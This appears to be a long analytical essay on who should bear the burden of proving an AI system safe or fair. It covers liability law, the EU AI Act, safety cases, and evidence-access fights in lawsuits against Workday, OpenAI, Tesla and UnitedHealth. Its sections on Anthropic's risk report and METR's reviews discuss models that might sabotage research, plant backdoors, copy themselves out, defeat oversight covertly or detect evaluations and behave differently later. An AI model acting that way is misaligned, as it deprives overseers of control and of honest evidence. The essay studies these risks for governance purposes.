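Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that liability law can reward firms for not testing. A person who sues over a chemical must prove that it can cause their illness, which is nearly impossible if nobody has studied the chemical. A manufacturer that runs the tests may be paying for evidence that plaintiffs will later use to win against it.

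Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20 per cent chance that the hiring model depends on age, and that it will cause £10 million of harm if it does. An audit costs £200,000, and repairing a faulty model costs £1 million. Without an audit, applicants have a 5 per cent chance of proving a real fault.

- If the vendor doesn't audit, its expected liability is 0.2 × 0.05 × £10 million, or £100,000.
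- If it audits and repairs any fault, its expected cost is £200,000 + 0.2 × £1 million, or £400,000.

The vendor saves £300,000 by skipping an audit that would have prevented an expected £2 million of harm. If applicants could prove a real fault half the time, expected liability would rise to £1 million and the vendor would audit. So Wagner's argument is strongest where outsiders can prove very little without the developer's own tests. A firm can also test but keep the results privileged, as Workday did with its bias data in *Mobley*.

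Wagner herself proposed keeping the dispute in court, rather than requiring prior approval, and moving the burden of proof on causation to manufacturers that had not tested adequately.

### What prior proof costs

Requiring proof before release means firms no longer benefit from not testing, because a firm that doesn't test can't sell. Critics answer that the requirement also blocks or delays useful products, and that the people this harms are hard to identify. If managers reading applications by hand discriminate against older applicants more than the model does, those applicants miss some interviews every year the model is delayed, but none of them can identify an interview they would have had.

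The expense also favours large firms. A £2 million dossier adds £200 per customer for a vendor with 10,000 customers and £200,000 per customer for a vendor with ten. The Toxic Substances Control Act favoured incumbents differently, by exempting existing chemicals from the review that a newer and possibly safer competitor had to pass.

REACH reduces the expense by requiring companies that register the same substance to share their data and split the cost. That works because benzene is the same substance whoever makes it. It would work less well for hiring models, because a test of one vendor's model is weak evidence about another's.

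These objections seem to justify limiting the rule rather than rejecting it. Pesticide regulators, for example, weigh benefits, and REACH requires less data for small quantities. A rule that made the vendor prove that age has no effect at all would be much harder to defend, because no finite number of tests can prove that.

### Precaution and the burden of proof

Requiring prior proof is different from applying the precautionary principle, though people often treat them as the same thing. The best-known version of the principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development, is that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This lowers the standard of proof for a regulator that wants to act, but the regulator still needs some evidence. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's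 General Court upheld a precautionary ban on antibiotics in animal feed but held that a purely hypothetical risk would not have justified one.

The Wingspread Statement, issued by a group of scientists and campaigners in 1998, goes further by putting the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. Under the Rio version, a regulator could suspend the hiring model after a few credible but inconclusive tests, whereas the Wingspread version would keep it off the market even if nobody had any evidence against it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the principle give no guidance, because not acting also carries risks, and one could equally demand proof that those are acceptable. The European Commission's 2000 policy paper on precaution treats a reversed burden as one option for particular kinds of product, not as part of the principle.

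### What the EU AI Act asks developers to show

Under the EU's AI Act, software that filters job applications is high-risk. Before selling it, the vendor must examine its training data for likely biases, test it against metrics chosen in advance and set up automatic logging. The vendor must also write technical documentation that explains the system's general logic, what it is designed to optimise, and the main design choices and the reasons for them. The documentation must contain signed test reports, including measures of potentially discriminatory effects.

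Vendors of hiring software assess their own compliance, sign a declaration and register the system, without needing an agency's prior approval. National authorities can later demand the documentation and data. They can also demand source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other tests and checks or found them insufficient. A breach may trigger the Product Liability Directive's presumption of defect.

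These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 that the duties would apply to hiring systems from December 2027.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It presumes that a model can pose a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. To rebut this presumption, the developer must convince the Commission that its model is an exception. Otherwise it must evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

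A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. When a signatory puts a new model on the market, it must give the Commission's AI Office a report justifying the decision to proceed. The report must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, how much safety margin is left, and what conditions would invalidate the justification. A developer that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

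This comes fairly close to a duty to persuade, but the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by demanding documents. If the documents are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can also evaluate the model itself or through independent experts. It can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model, and can impose fines. To fine a developer, the Commission would probably have to prove the infringement, as it does in competition cases.

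### The safety case

The justification that the code requires resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The regulator must accept an operator's safety case before the operator can start work.

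A safety case divides a broad claim into narrower ones that somebody can check. The hiring vendor might claim that its model does not disadvantage older applicants for office jobs. It would support this with the narrower claims that changing the dates on an application doesn't change its rank, that shortlisting rates differ little between age groups, and that the vendor repeats both tests whenever it retrains the model. A critic can then attack a specific step, perhaps by pointing out that the tests used only applications in English.

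A safety case doesn't guarantee an honest argument. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case had missed the danger. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave partly blamed a general assumption among the people who prepared the safety case that the aircraft was "safe anyway".

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of argument for the safety of advanced AI. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, or that it would behave well even if it could do harm. Only the last argument depends mainly on how the model works internally.

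### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is one of the most detailed attempts by an AI developer to make such an argument. One section is about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Such a model, working inside Anthropic or another organisation, might sabotage safety research, plant a backdoor in code or copy itself to outside computers. The report covers the models Anthropic had on July 15, 2026, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal system called Model 2.

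According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. It supports the rating with eight claims. The central one is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which are abilities to defeat the company's oversight on purpose. Other claims build on it:

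- The misbehaviour Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to do severe harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in most situations is very unlikely, because Anthropic has tested and monitored these models and their predecessors without finding any.
- Severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations is harder to exclude, but the expected harm from it is low.
- If a model did act on known or situation-specific misalignment, monitoring would probably let the company stop it in time.

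The second and third of these treat a failure to find something as evidence that it isn't there. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find it if it were there. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 5 per cent chance of being severely misaligned before anyone looks. If oversight would expose the problem 90 per cent of the time, finding nothing reduces the chance to about 0.5 per cent. If oversight would expose it only 20 per cent of the time, finding nothing reduces the chance to about 4 per cent. If a model had strong covert capabilities, Anthropic would be in the second situation without knowing it.

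Anthropic concedes much of this. It acknowledges that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, that capabilities or tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

### METR's review

METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from advanced AI, reviewed that section. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

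A court would recognise this position, in which the conclusion is probably true but the party asserting it has not proved it on the grounds it gave. The grounds matter because an argument from limited capability gets weaker as models become more capable, whereas good evidence about a model's aims, or about the monitoring, might carry over to the next model.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the evidence described there supported the conclusion, but they could not confirm that the monitoring performed as described or run their own tests on Model 2. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing and METR changed no conclusions. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these made the reviewers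 think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than an outsider would conclude from the public report alone.

METR had raised similar problems before, warning in its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report that misaligned reasoning could occur without the evaluations revealing it. In March, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly over the possibility that Claude Opus 4.6 could detect when it was being evaluated, which would weaken the assessment of its alignment. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that another argument in the February report, about AI automating research, did not adequately support its conclusion. That argument had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

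More access has helped, but readers still cannot see all the evidence that reviewers see. For the August report's section on automated research, Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that the details could help competitors. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about what it shows.

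### Who decides whether the showing is enough

A pesticide applicant must persuade the EPA before it can sell its product, whereas Anthropic judges its own risk report. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog.

It is unclear what Anthropic would lose if it failed to persuade anyone else. When METR found the February argument inadequate, the expected result was a revised report (METR, 2026). The advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised the company because its current safety policy drops its unilateral commitment to slow or stop if it can't give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.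 Flexibility is valuable when nobody knows how to measure these risks well, but without a consequence for failure, the report is closer to disclosure than to proof.

Amodei has promised outside evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and has close social ties to AI companies, and METR itself discloses some of these ties. The objection about authority is more serious, because even a perfectly independent METR could not refuse a product. Pesticide studies come from laboratories that the manufacturer pays, which is a worse conflict than friendship, but the system still has some force because the EPA can inspect the laboratory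 and refuse the product.

Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of verification is premature because companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra thinks the field first needs far more published evidence about what companies do and how well it works, so that outside scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators. This is a good reason not to write a detailed pass mark into law yet, but a weaker reason to leave the release decision with developers, since the EPA also had to begin registering pesticides before toxicologists had settled their methods.

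A rule that applies at release would also miss much of the risk from a developer's internal use of its models. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, and it considers catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models unlikely compared with harm from its own internal use. METR (2026) regards periodic assessment of a whole company as much more promising than assessing one model when it is released. Repeated checks also catch safeguards that a company has adopted but isn't running. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against bioweapons assistance had not been running on a large body of contractors' chats for about eleven months, according to The Next Web.

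### Testing or internal function

No major jurisdiction appears to require a developer to prove what a learned model computes internally. The EU AI Act requires developers to document a system's logic and design, but they can do that without knowing, for example, whether their neural network estimates age. The Act's other requirements are mainly testing and risk management.

Other regimes that check AI before use also rely on tests. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, largely on evidence of how they perform or how they compare with devices already on sale. China requires providers of public chatbots to complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before launch, and the assessment standard requires acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of test questions. New York City requires an independent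 bias audit within the year before an employer uses an automated hiring tool. The audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity, but not age, and the law sets no pass mark, so the applicant's hiring model could comply even if it ranked every older applicant below every younger one.

For the hiring model, requiring tests would be enough if the rule specified paired applications and shortlisting rates. Misalignment is harder to test for because the claim is about how a model will behave when given opportunities the tests don't offer. A model that detects an evaluation can pass it and behave differently later, as some cars did with emissions tests. Evidence of how the model works internally would help most here, but a regulator that required it today would probably have to refuse every large model or accept explanations it couldn't check.

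## The view that challengers need access, not a different burden

The fifth view keeps the burden of proof where it is and gives challengers access to the evidence. The main argument for it is that access makes rulings more accurate. When a court moves the burden to the vendor, it decides who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, but it learns nothing more about the model. A vendor whose model ignores age may then lose because it can't prove that it does. With access, a challenger can test the model on 5,000 paired applications. The court learns something from either result, so fewer cases depend on who bears the burden. Access is also a smaller legal change, because courts already have the power to order it.

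Developmentally disabled people in Idaho won *K.W. v. Armstrong* by gaining access to the details of a statistical tool. The state had used the tool to cut their Medicaid budgets and did not explain it. Cen and colleagues recount that the plaintiffs obtained the tool's training data, the weight it gave each variable, and every participant's inputs and outputs. The plaintiffs also learned that the state had never tested the tool for accuracy or bias. In 2016 the judge held that the tool was arbitrary, without shifting the burden of proof. The tool was a fairly simple formula, though, so an expert who had the numbers could work out what it did.

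### Why access is hard to get

Cen, Ismael and Zheng call the general problem the "privatization of proof". A developer that controls the evidence can demand that a challenger justify each request for it, but the facts that would justify the request are in the evidence being withheld. The developer can argue that the request is unnecessary, perhaps because a published description of the method is enough. It can also argue that disclosure would cost too much or reveal secrets, however good the challenger's reasons are.

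Some challengers do escape this circle. Derek Mobley, who is suing Workday, could point to a rejection that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The judge thought the speed and pattern of his rejections made automated screening plausible, so the case went on to disclosure. According to Cen and colleagues, the court then accepted Workday's statement that it had no bias-evaluation data, which Workday based on the claim that its tool was "an algorithm, not a model". Yet Workday said in a fact sheet that it had tested the tool statistically for bias.

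The seven kinds of access that Cen's group find unequal would look like this in the hiring case:

- **the model**, to run it or inspect its weights
- **data**, such as the past applications it learned from
- **documentation** of why the vendor designed it as it did
- **logs** of the scores real applicants received
- **expertise** in testing such models
- **computing power** for large tests
- **infrastructure**, meaning the software and systems that make such tests practical

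Their most useful claim is that one kind of access can often replace another. An applicant who can't get the weights might learn enough from unlimited queries and a sample of logs. But the substitute has to provide the evidence the legal claim requires. Workday agreed to produce the training data for a model that represents skills. That data would show what the model learned from, but not how real applicants scored, and the *Mobley* plaintiffs need those scores to prove a pattern.

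### A three-part test

To settle disputes over access, Cen and colleagues propose a test with three steps.

1. The judge compares what each side has, across the seven kinds of access. The request fails if the challenger can already prove the claim, or couldn't prove it even with everything the developer has.
2. The judge identifies a baseline, which is the least access that would let the challenger reproduce the elements of the claim. The request passes if

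   requested benefit ÷ requested risk ≥ baseline benefit ÷ baseline risk

3. The developer can offer a substitute, such as a neutral expert's review. The substitute must be as useful for proving the claim, and its ratio of benefit to risk must be no worse.

In the hiring case, the applicant would pass the first step because the vendor holds the model and the results. For a similar case, Cen and her co-authors suggest a baseline of query access, information on how the employer uses the system and possibly an anonymised sample of applications. Suppose, with invented figures, that this baseline is worth £400,000 to the applicant and exposes the vendor to an expected loss of £20,000, a ratio of 20. A request that adds the vendor's own test results might be worth £900,000 and risk £40,000, a ratio of 22.5, so it passes. A request that also includes the weights might be worth £2 million and risk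 £500,000, a ratio of 4, so it fails. If the vendor feared that outsiders could use queries to copy its model, it could offer to run the applicant's paired applications itself while a neutral expert watched.

A judge probably could not find these numbers. The risk depends on the value of a secret and the chance of a leak, and the vendor knows the value best and has a reason to exaggerate it. Cen's group define the benefit as what the challenger would have to spend to get equivalent access some other way, because nobody can know in advance whether the access will prove the claim. This definition can assign a large benefit to access that is of little use. If the model cost £50 million to train, the weights would be worth about £50 million to the applicant. The last request would then pass with a ratio of about 100, even in a case about shortlisting rates, where the weights add little to the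 logs.

Ratios leave out scale, so a judge who relies on them can reject a request worth granting. The judge could avoid putting prices on anything by asking whether a request is, say, twice as useful as the baseline but ten times as risky. But a request worth £1.5 million that risks £100,000 has a benefit-to-risk ratio of 15 and fails against a baseline ratio of 20, although it offers £1.1 million more benefit than the baseline for only £80,000 more risk.

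At the first step, the applicant's ability to prove the claim with full access depends partly on whether the claim is true, which the judge doesn't know yet. So the judge can sensibly ask only whether the access would settle the question.

The test therefore works better as a list of questions than as a calculation. The baseline is its best idea because it ties access to what the challenger must prove rather than to everything the developer knows.

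### OpenAI's training data and chat logs

The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that they had trained models on millions of its articles and that ChatGPT reproduced some of them. Other publishers joined the litigation. The plaintiffs needed to search the training data to see what OpenAI had copied, and ChatGPT's conversation logs to see what ChatGPT had reproduced.

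OpenAI offered to let the publishers' experts do the first search, on two virtual machines under tight restrictions. In November 2024, after the experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI engineers erased their programs and search results from one of the machines, according to Cen and colleagues. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure or file names, so the publishers could no longer rely on the recovered data to trace their articles. OpenAI blamed the way the publishers had handled the system. The publishers then asked OpenAI to admit what it had copied, in nearly 500 million separate requests by OpenAI's count. They eventually agreed with OpenAI on a search for the publishers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles. That search will miss a paraphrase on another site.

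The logs caused a second dispute. The publishers learned in November 2024 that OpenAI had not been preserving them. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep logs it would otherwise delete. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are infringing copyright. The general duty to preserve new logs ended in September 2025.

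Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million logs with identifying details removed. OpenAI had proposed to search for conversations involving the publishers' work and hand over only those. The other logs mattered partly because they could bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence. Stein affirmed Wang's orders in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

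Twenty million logs are more than enough for an estimate, even though OpenAI held tens of billions. If one conversation in 100,000 reproduced an article, a random sample of that size would contain about 200 of them, give or take 30. The sample would mislead only if it weren't random, for example because such conversations were more likely to have disappeared, or if OpenAI had changed the product before the conversations took place. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to block such copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Logs from after OpenAI installed the filter show what ChatGPT displayed, which may be less than what the model could reproduce.

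In July the publishers, filing as the News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They say OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently, when it had been running such searches since before they sued. They also accuse it of deleting or compressing billions of conversations and replacing millions of the logs they had requested. The public version of their motion redacts the key testimony, so outsiders can't judge how well that testimony supports the first allegation. OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*). In early November the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling on fair use (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included,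 against New York Times*).

Even if OpenAI's account is right, the parties have spent over two years and a lot of money on access. A rejected applicant acting alone couldn't have spent that much time and money.

### Whether the algorithm decided at all

Companies can also resist disclosure by saying people made the decision and the software only helped. *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* concerns nH Predict, a program that projects how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth used it to deny care to people on its Medicare plans, although their insurance documents promised that physicians and clinical staff would make these decisions. UnitedHealth says the program is only a guide.

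In a 2025 *Order*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused UnitedHealth's request to limit the first stage of disclosure to whether the program nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases. Cen and colleagues point out that, under UnitedHealth's plan, a physician's signature on a denial might have decided the case before anyone learned how often physicians overrode the program. The plaintiffs allege that managers set targets to keep stays within 1 per cent of the program's projections and disciplined staff who departed from them.

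In March 2026, a further *Order* by Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) compelled UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to do and whether they designed it to replace physicians. The company also had to produce its AI review board's documents and some records of how it evaluated and paid staff. Elkins refused access to the program's source code, data and rules because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to whether UnitedHealth had broken a promise about who decides. The result is close to Cen's baseline, though Elkins did not use a mathematical argument to reach it.

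The order also contains a small example of the circle. The plaintiffs wanted documents about two other kinds of facility. UnitedHealth submitted a declaration that it didn't use nH Predict there, the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary, and Elkins refused the request. The declaration may well be true, but the plaintiffs had no way to check it.

The plaintiffs also claim an error rate of about 90 per cent, but they base it on denials reversed on appeal, and they say that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure is weak evidence about the other denials. A random sample of case files would provide much better evidence, which is a good argument for access. In May 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the deadlines for disclosure and for deciding whether the case can proceed as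 a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

*Huskey v. State Farm* has moved even more slowly. Two Black homeowners allege that the insurer's software scrutinises Black customers' claims more closely. They cite a survey of about 800 policyholders in which Black claimants were 39 per cent more likely to have to submit extra paperwork. Judge Virginia Kendall found a plausible connection between the disparities and State Farm's policy and let part of the case proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023).

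The court limited the first phase of disclosure to identifying the tools. The roughly 14,700 pages produced confirmed that State Farm used nearly two dozen tools, but didn't show whether anyone had tested them for racial bias. State Farm then asked the court to decide on that record whether the case could proceed as a class action. It argued that claims depend on each handler's discretion, and that an overall racial gap can't show whether the software or the handlers caused it. The statistical point is fair, but the plaintiffs could answer it only with each tool's inputs and outputs for individual claims, which they had not yet received. In June 2025 the court rejected State Farm's request and ordered the second phase of disclosure. That phase was continuing in February 2026, according to *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* (Haska and Younas, 2023), a case summary updated that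 month.

### Tesla's crash data

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs obtained the most important data without Tesla finding it for them. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system, when he looked down for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV with two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured.

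Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car sent Tesla a record of what its cameras had detected, then marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla told the plaintiffs it didn't have the data. In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the car's Autopilot computer from the Florida Highway Patrol, and a hacker working for them found the data within minutes in a copy of the computer's contents. Tesla then said the data had been on its servers all along.

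The record showed that the car had detected a pedestrian about 116 feet away, a distance it would cover in 1.3 seconds at 62 mph. The plaintiffs used this to argue that the car had failed to warn McGee, and Tesla used it to argue that he would have had time to react if he had been watching the road.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. It awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in July.

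The plaintiffs bore the burden of proof and won, as supporters of the access view would hope. But they were lucky that the police had kept the computer for five years, and the hacker says Tesla's tighter controls would stop him from recovering such data today. A rejected job applicant could not recover data this way, because the hiring model runs on the vendor's servers.

Unless challengers get lucky, they depend on how diligently the developer searches its own records. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case, a Meta witness testified that the company had found no evidence of what it had downloaded from a pirate library, but the logs turned up later. Cen and colleagues report that the plaintiffs discovered an important internal database only because another document linked to it. By the time the court ordered a search of the database in November 2025, Meta had already won on fair use.

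### Trade secrets, privacy and cost

Developers have good reasons to object to some requests. If a hiring model's weights leaked, a competitor could copy years of work, applicants could learn to game the scores, and no court order could make the weights secret again. A competitor might sue mainly to see the weights. Privacy is a stronger objection in some ways, because the people whose conversations OpenAI had to produce were not parties to the case. Even after names are removed from account records, the chats can still contain names and illnesses that people typed in.

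Courts usually protect confidential material with a protective order, as in *Pickett*, the New Jersey DNA case. In the OpenAI litigation, Wang relied on such an order, the removal of identifying details and the reduction to 20 million logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). But safeguards can also make access useless. The publishers say that OpenAI redacted the logs so heavily that they became unusable. In *Pickett*, TrueAllele's developer had offered access to its source code only to reviewers who took handwritten notes and accepted an automatic $1 million liability. The court thought these terms made meaningful review impossible.

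A judge can also appoint a neutral expert, who examines the model and reports only the answer. This protects the secret well, but the applicant must trust the expert's choice of tests. Supervised testing lets the applicant choose the tests without seeing the weights. It is probably the best compromise for most claims about what a hiring model's scores depend on, if somebody independent keeps a copy of the results.

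Objections about cost also need checking. In litigation over Michigan's automated system for detecting benefit fraud, one state department estimated that compliance might cost more than $1 million. The benefits agency proposed to open claimants' records screen by screen, print each page and scan the printouts. The other side thought a single database query would be enough. According to Cen and colleagues, the court refused to let the agency use its control of the system to make the most burdensome method the starting point.

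European data protection law gives some people a right to an explanation without a lawsuit. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check found her credit inadequate. The credit agency cited trade secrecy and would not fully explain the result. The European Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

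The court also held that a country can't have a general rule that excludes this right whenever a trade secret is at stake. The company must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see.

This could help a European job applicant a good deal. A statement that the score would have been eight points higher with a graduation year of 2012 is evidence that the score depends on graduation year, and the applicant can ask for it without first having evidence of discrimination. But the vendor writes the explanation, and it covers only one person, so it can't reveal a pattern. The right also applies only to automated decisions with significant effects. A vendor could reply that a recruiter made the decision, which would raise the argument in *Lokken* again. In *SCHUFA* (2023), though,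 the court treated a credit score as a decision in itself where lenders relied on it heavily.

### Adverse inference

If a party withholds or destroys evidence, or doesn't call an obvious witness, a court may draw an adverse inference, which means concluding that the evidence would have hurt that party. This risk gives developers a reason to cooperate. Cen's group would let a developer accept an adverse inference instead of giving access.

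American federal courts limit the inference that a judge or jury may draw from lost electronic records. Under Rule 37(e) of the civil procedure rules, if a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep records that it should have kept for litigation, and nobody can restore or replace them, the judge may order measures to cure the harm to the other side. But the judge may presume that the records were unfavourable, or tell the jury to, only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of them. In *Benavides*, Bloom did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but she ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering the data.

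Courts have more freedom when a party disobeys an order to disclose, because they can then treat the disputed facts as proved. The News Plaintiffs rely on both rules. They want the court to find that ChatGPT's logs contain, or would have shown, substantial copying of their work, and to instruct the jury that this finding is binding. That would prove much of that part of their case.

English courts use common sense to decide what to infer from a missing witness. In *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), a postman alleged race discrimination after Royal Mail rejected him for more than 30 jobs, and the company didn't call the people who had made the decisions. The Supreme Court held that the employment tribunal was entitled to draw no inference from their absence. An applicant should therefore bring other evidence and not rely only on the vendor's silence.

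A vendor's refusal to allow testing is stronger evidence against it when innocent vendors would rarely refuse. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a vendor's model uses age, and that 90 per cent of vendors whose models use age would refuse testing. If 60 per cent of vendors whose models don't use age would also refuse, to protect their secrets, a refusal raises the chance only to 27 per cent. If a good protective order cut that 60 per cent to 10 per cent, a refusal would raise the chance to 69 per cent. A court therefore has much better grounds for an adverse inference if the vendor still refuses after the court has offered to protect its secrets.

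A gap remains because American courts generally draw no inference from a valid claim of attorney-client privilege. A jury in *Mobley* therefore could not ordinarily assume that Workday's privileged bias tests went badly.

### What a cryptographic proof can establish

An applicant who gets to test a model may still doubt that it is the one used to reject them. Cryptography can settle that question without revealing the model.

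The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short string of characters computed from the model's weights. Nobody can feasibly work out the weights from the string or find different weights that produce the same string. When the model scores an application, the vendor can produce a zero-knowledge proof, a file showing that the committed weights gave this score for this application. Anyone can check the file without learning the weights. If the vendor published its commitment in January and the applicant applied in March, the vendor can't pass off a repaired model as the original after a lawsuit begins.

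*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) suggested that organisations could use such tools to show that they had applied the same rule to everyone. Proofs for large models take a lot of computation but have become practical for some purposes. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported generating a proof for a run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. A vendor could limit the computation by storing applications and producing proofs only for the decisions that people challenge. Proof systems usually work with whole numbers, so the proof may apply to a slightly rounded version of the model.

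A vendor could also prove the result of a whole test, for example that in 5,000 specified pairs of applications differing only in graduation year, the two scores were never more than one point apart. This would give the applicant much of what supervised testing offers. But the proof would cover only those pairs, and it wouldn't show that they resembled real applications, that the vendor had recorded the applicant's details correctly, or that the employer followed the score.

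A proof also can't show what a computation means. To prove that the model doesn't estimate age, someone must first translate "estimate age" into a statement about numbers, and the parties may disagree about the translation. A vendor could prove that one internal variable had the value 0.73 when the model processed the application, but it would take other evidence to show whether 0.73 was an estimate of the applicant's age.

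## How much anyone can prove about what a model computes

All five views assume that whoever bears the burden of proof can supply the proof. Researchers have tested this assumption on learned models by planting hidden behaviour in them and asking others to find it, and by counting how many explanations fit a single network. The results are fairly encouraging for claims about what a model's scores depend on, but much less so for claims about how the model produces those scores.

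### What each kind of test establishes

An expert who can only query the hiring model sends it applications and records the scores. Ten thousand typical applications would show how the model treats applications like those, but not why, or how good the expert is at spotting faults. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) tests an auditor's skill by planting flaws in medical prediction models and asking an AI system, GPT-6 Astra, to audit them with only a calculator and a function that returns each model's predictions. Flawed and clean models answered every call in the same form, so an error message couldn't reveal a flaw. A court could ask for a similar test of an auditor, since a known error rate is one of the *Daubert* factors.

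Changing one input while holding the others fixed, as in the applicant's paired tests, can show that the score depends on that input. If changing the graduation year consistently changes the score, that is strong evidence that the model uses it, but finding no change proves less. If 5,000 randomly chosen pairs show no effect, we can be 95 per cent confident that the year matters in fewer than about 3 in 5,000 such applications, or 0.06 per cent. For a vendor that scores a million applications a year, that still allows up to 600 affected people. A rule that applies to one application in 100,000 would go undetected about 95 per cent of the time.

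Probes can show that the model's internal activity contains information about age, but not that the model uses it. A powerful probe can also itself calculate age from dates that the model has merely passed along, so a careful expert uses a simple probe and checks how well it predicts meaningless labels.

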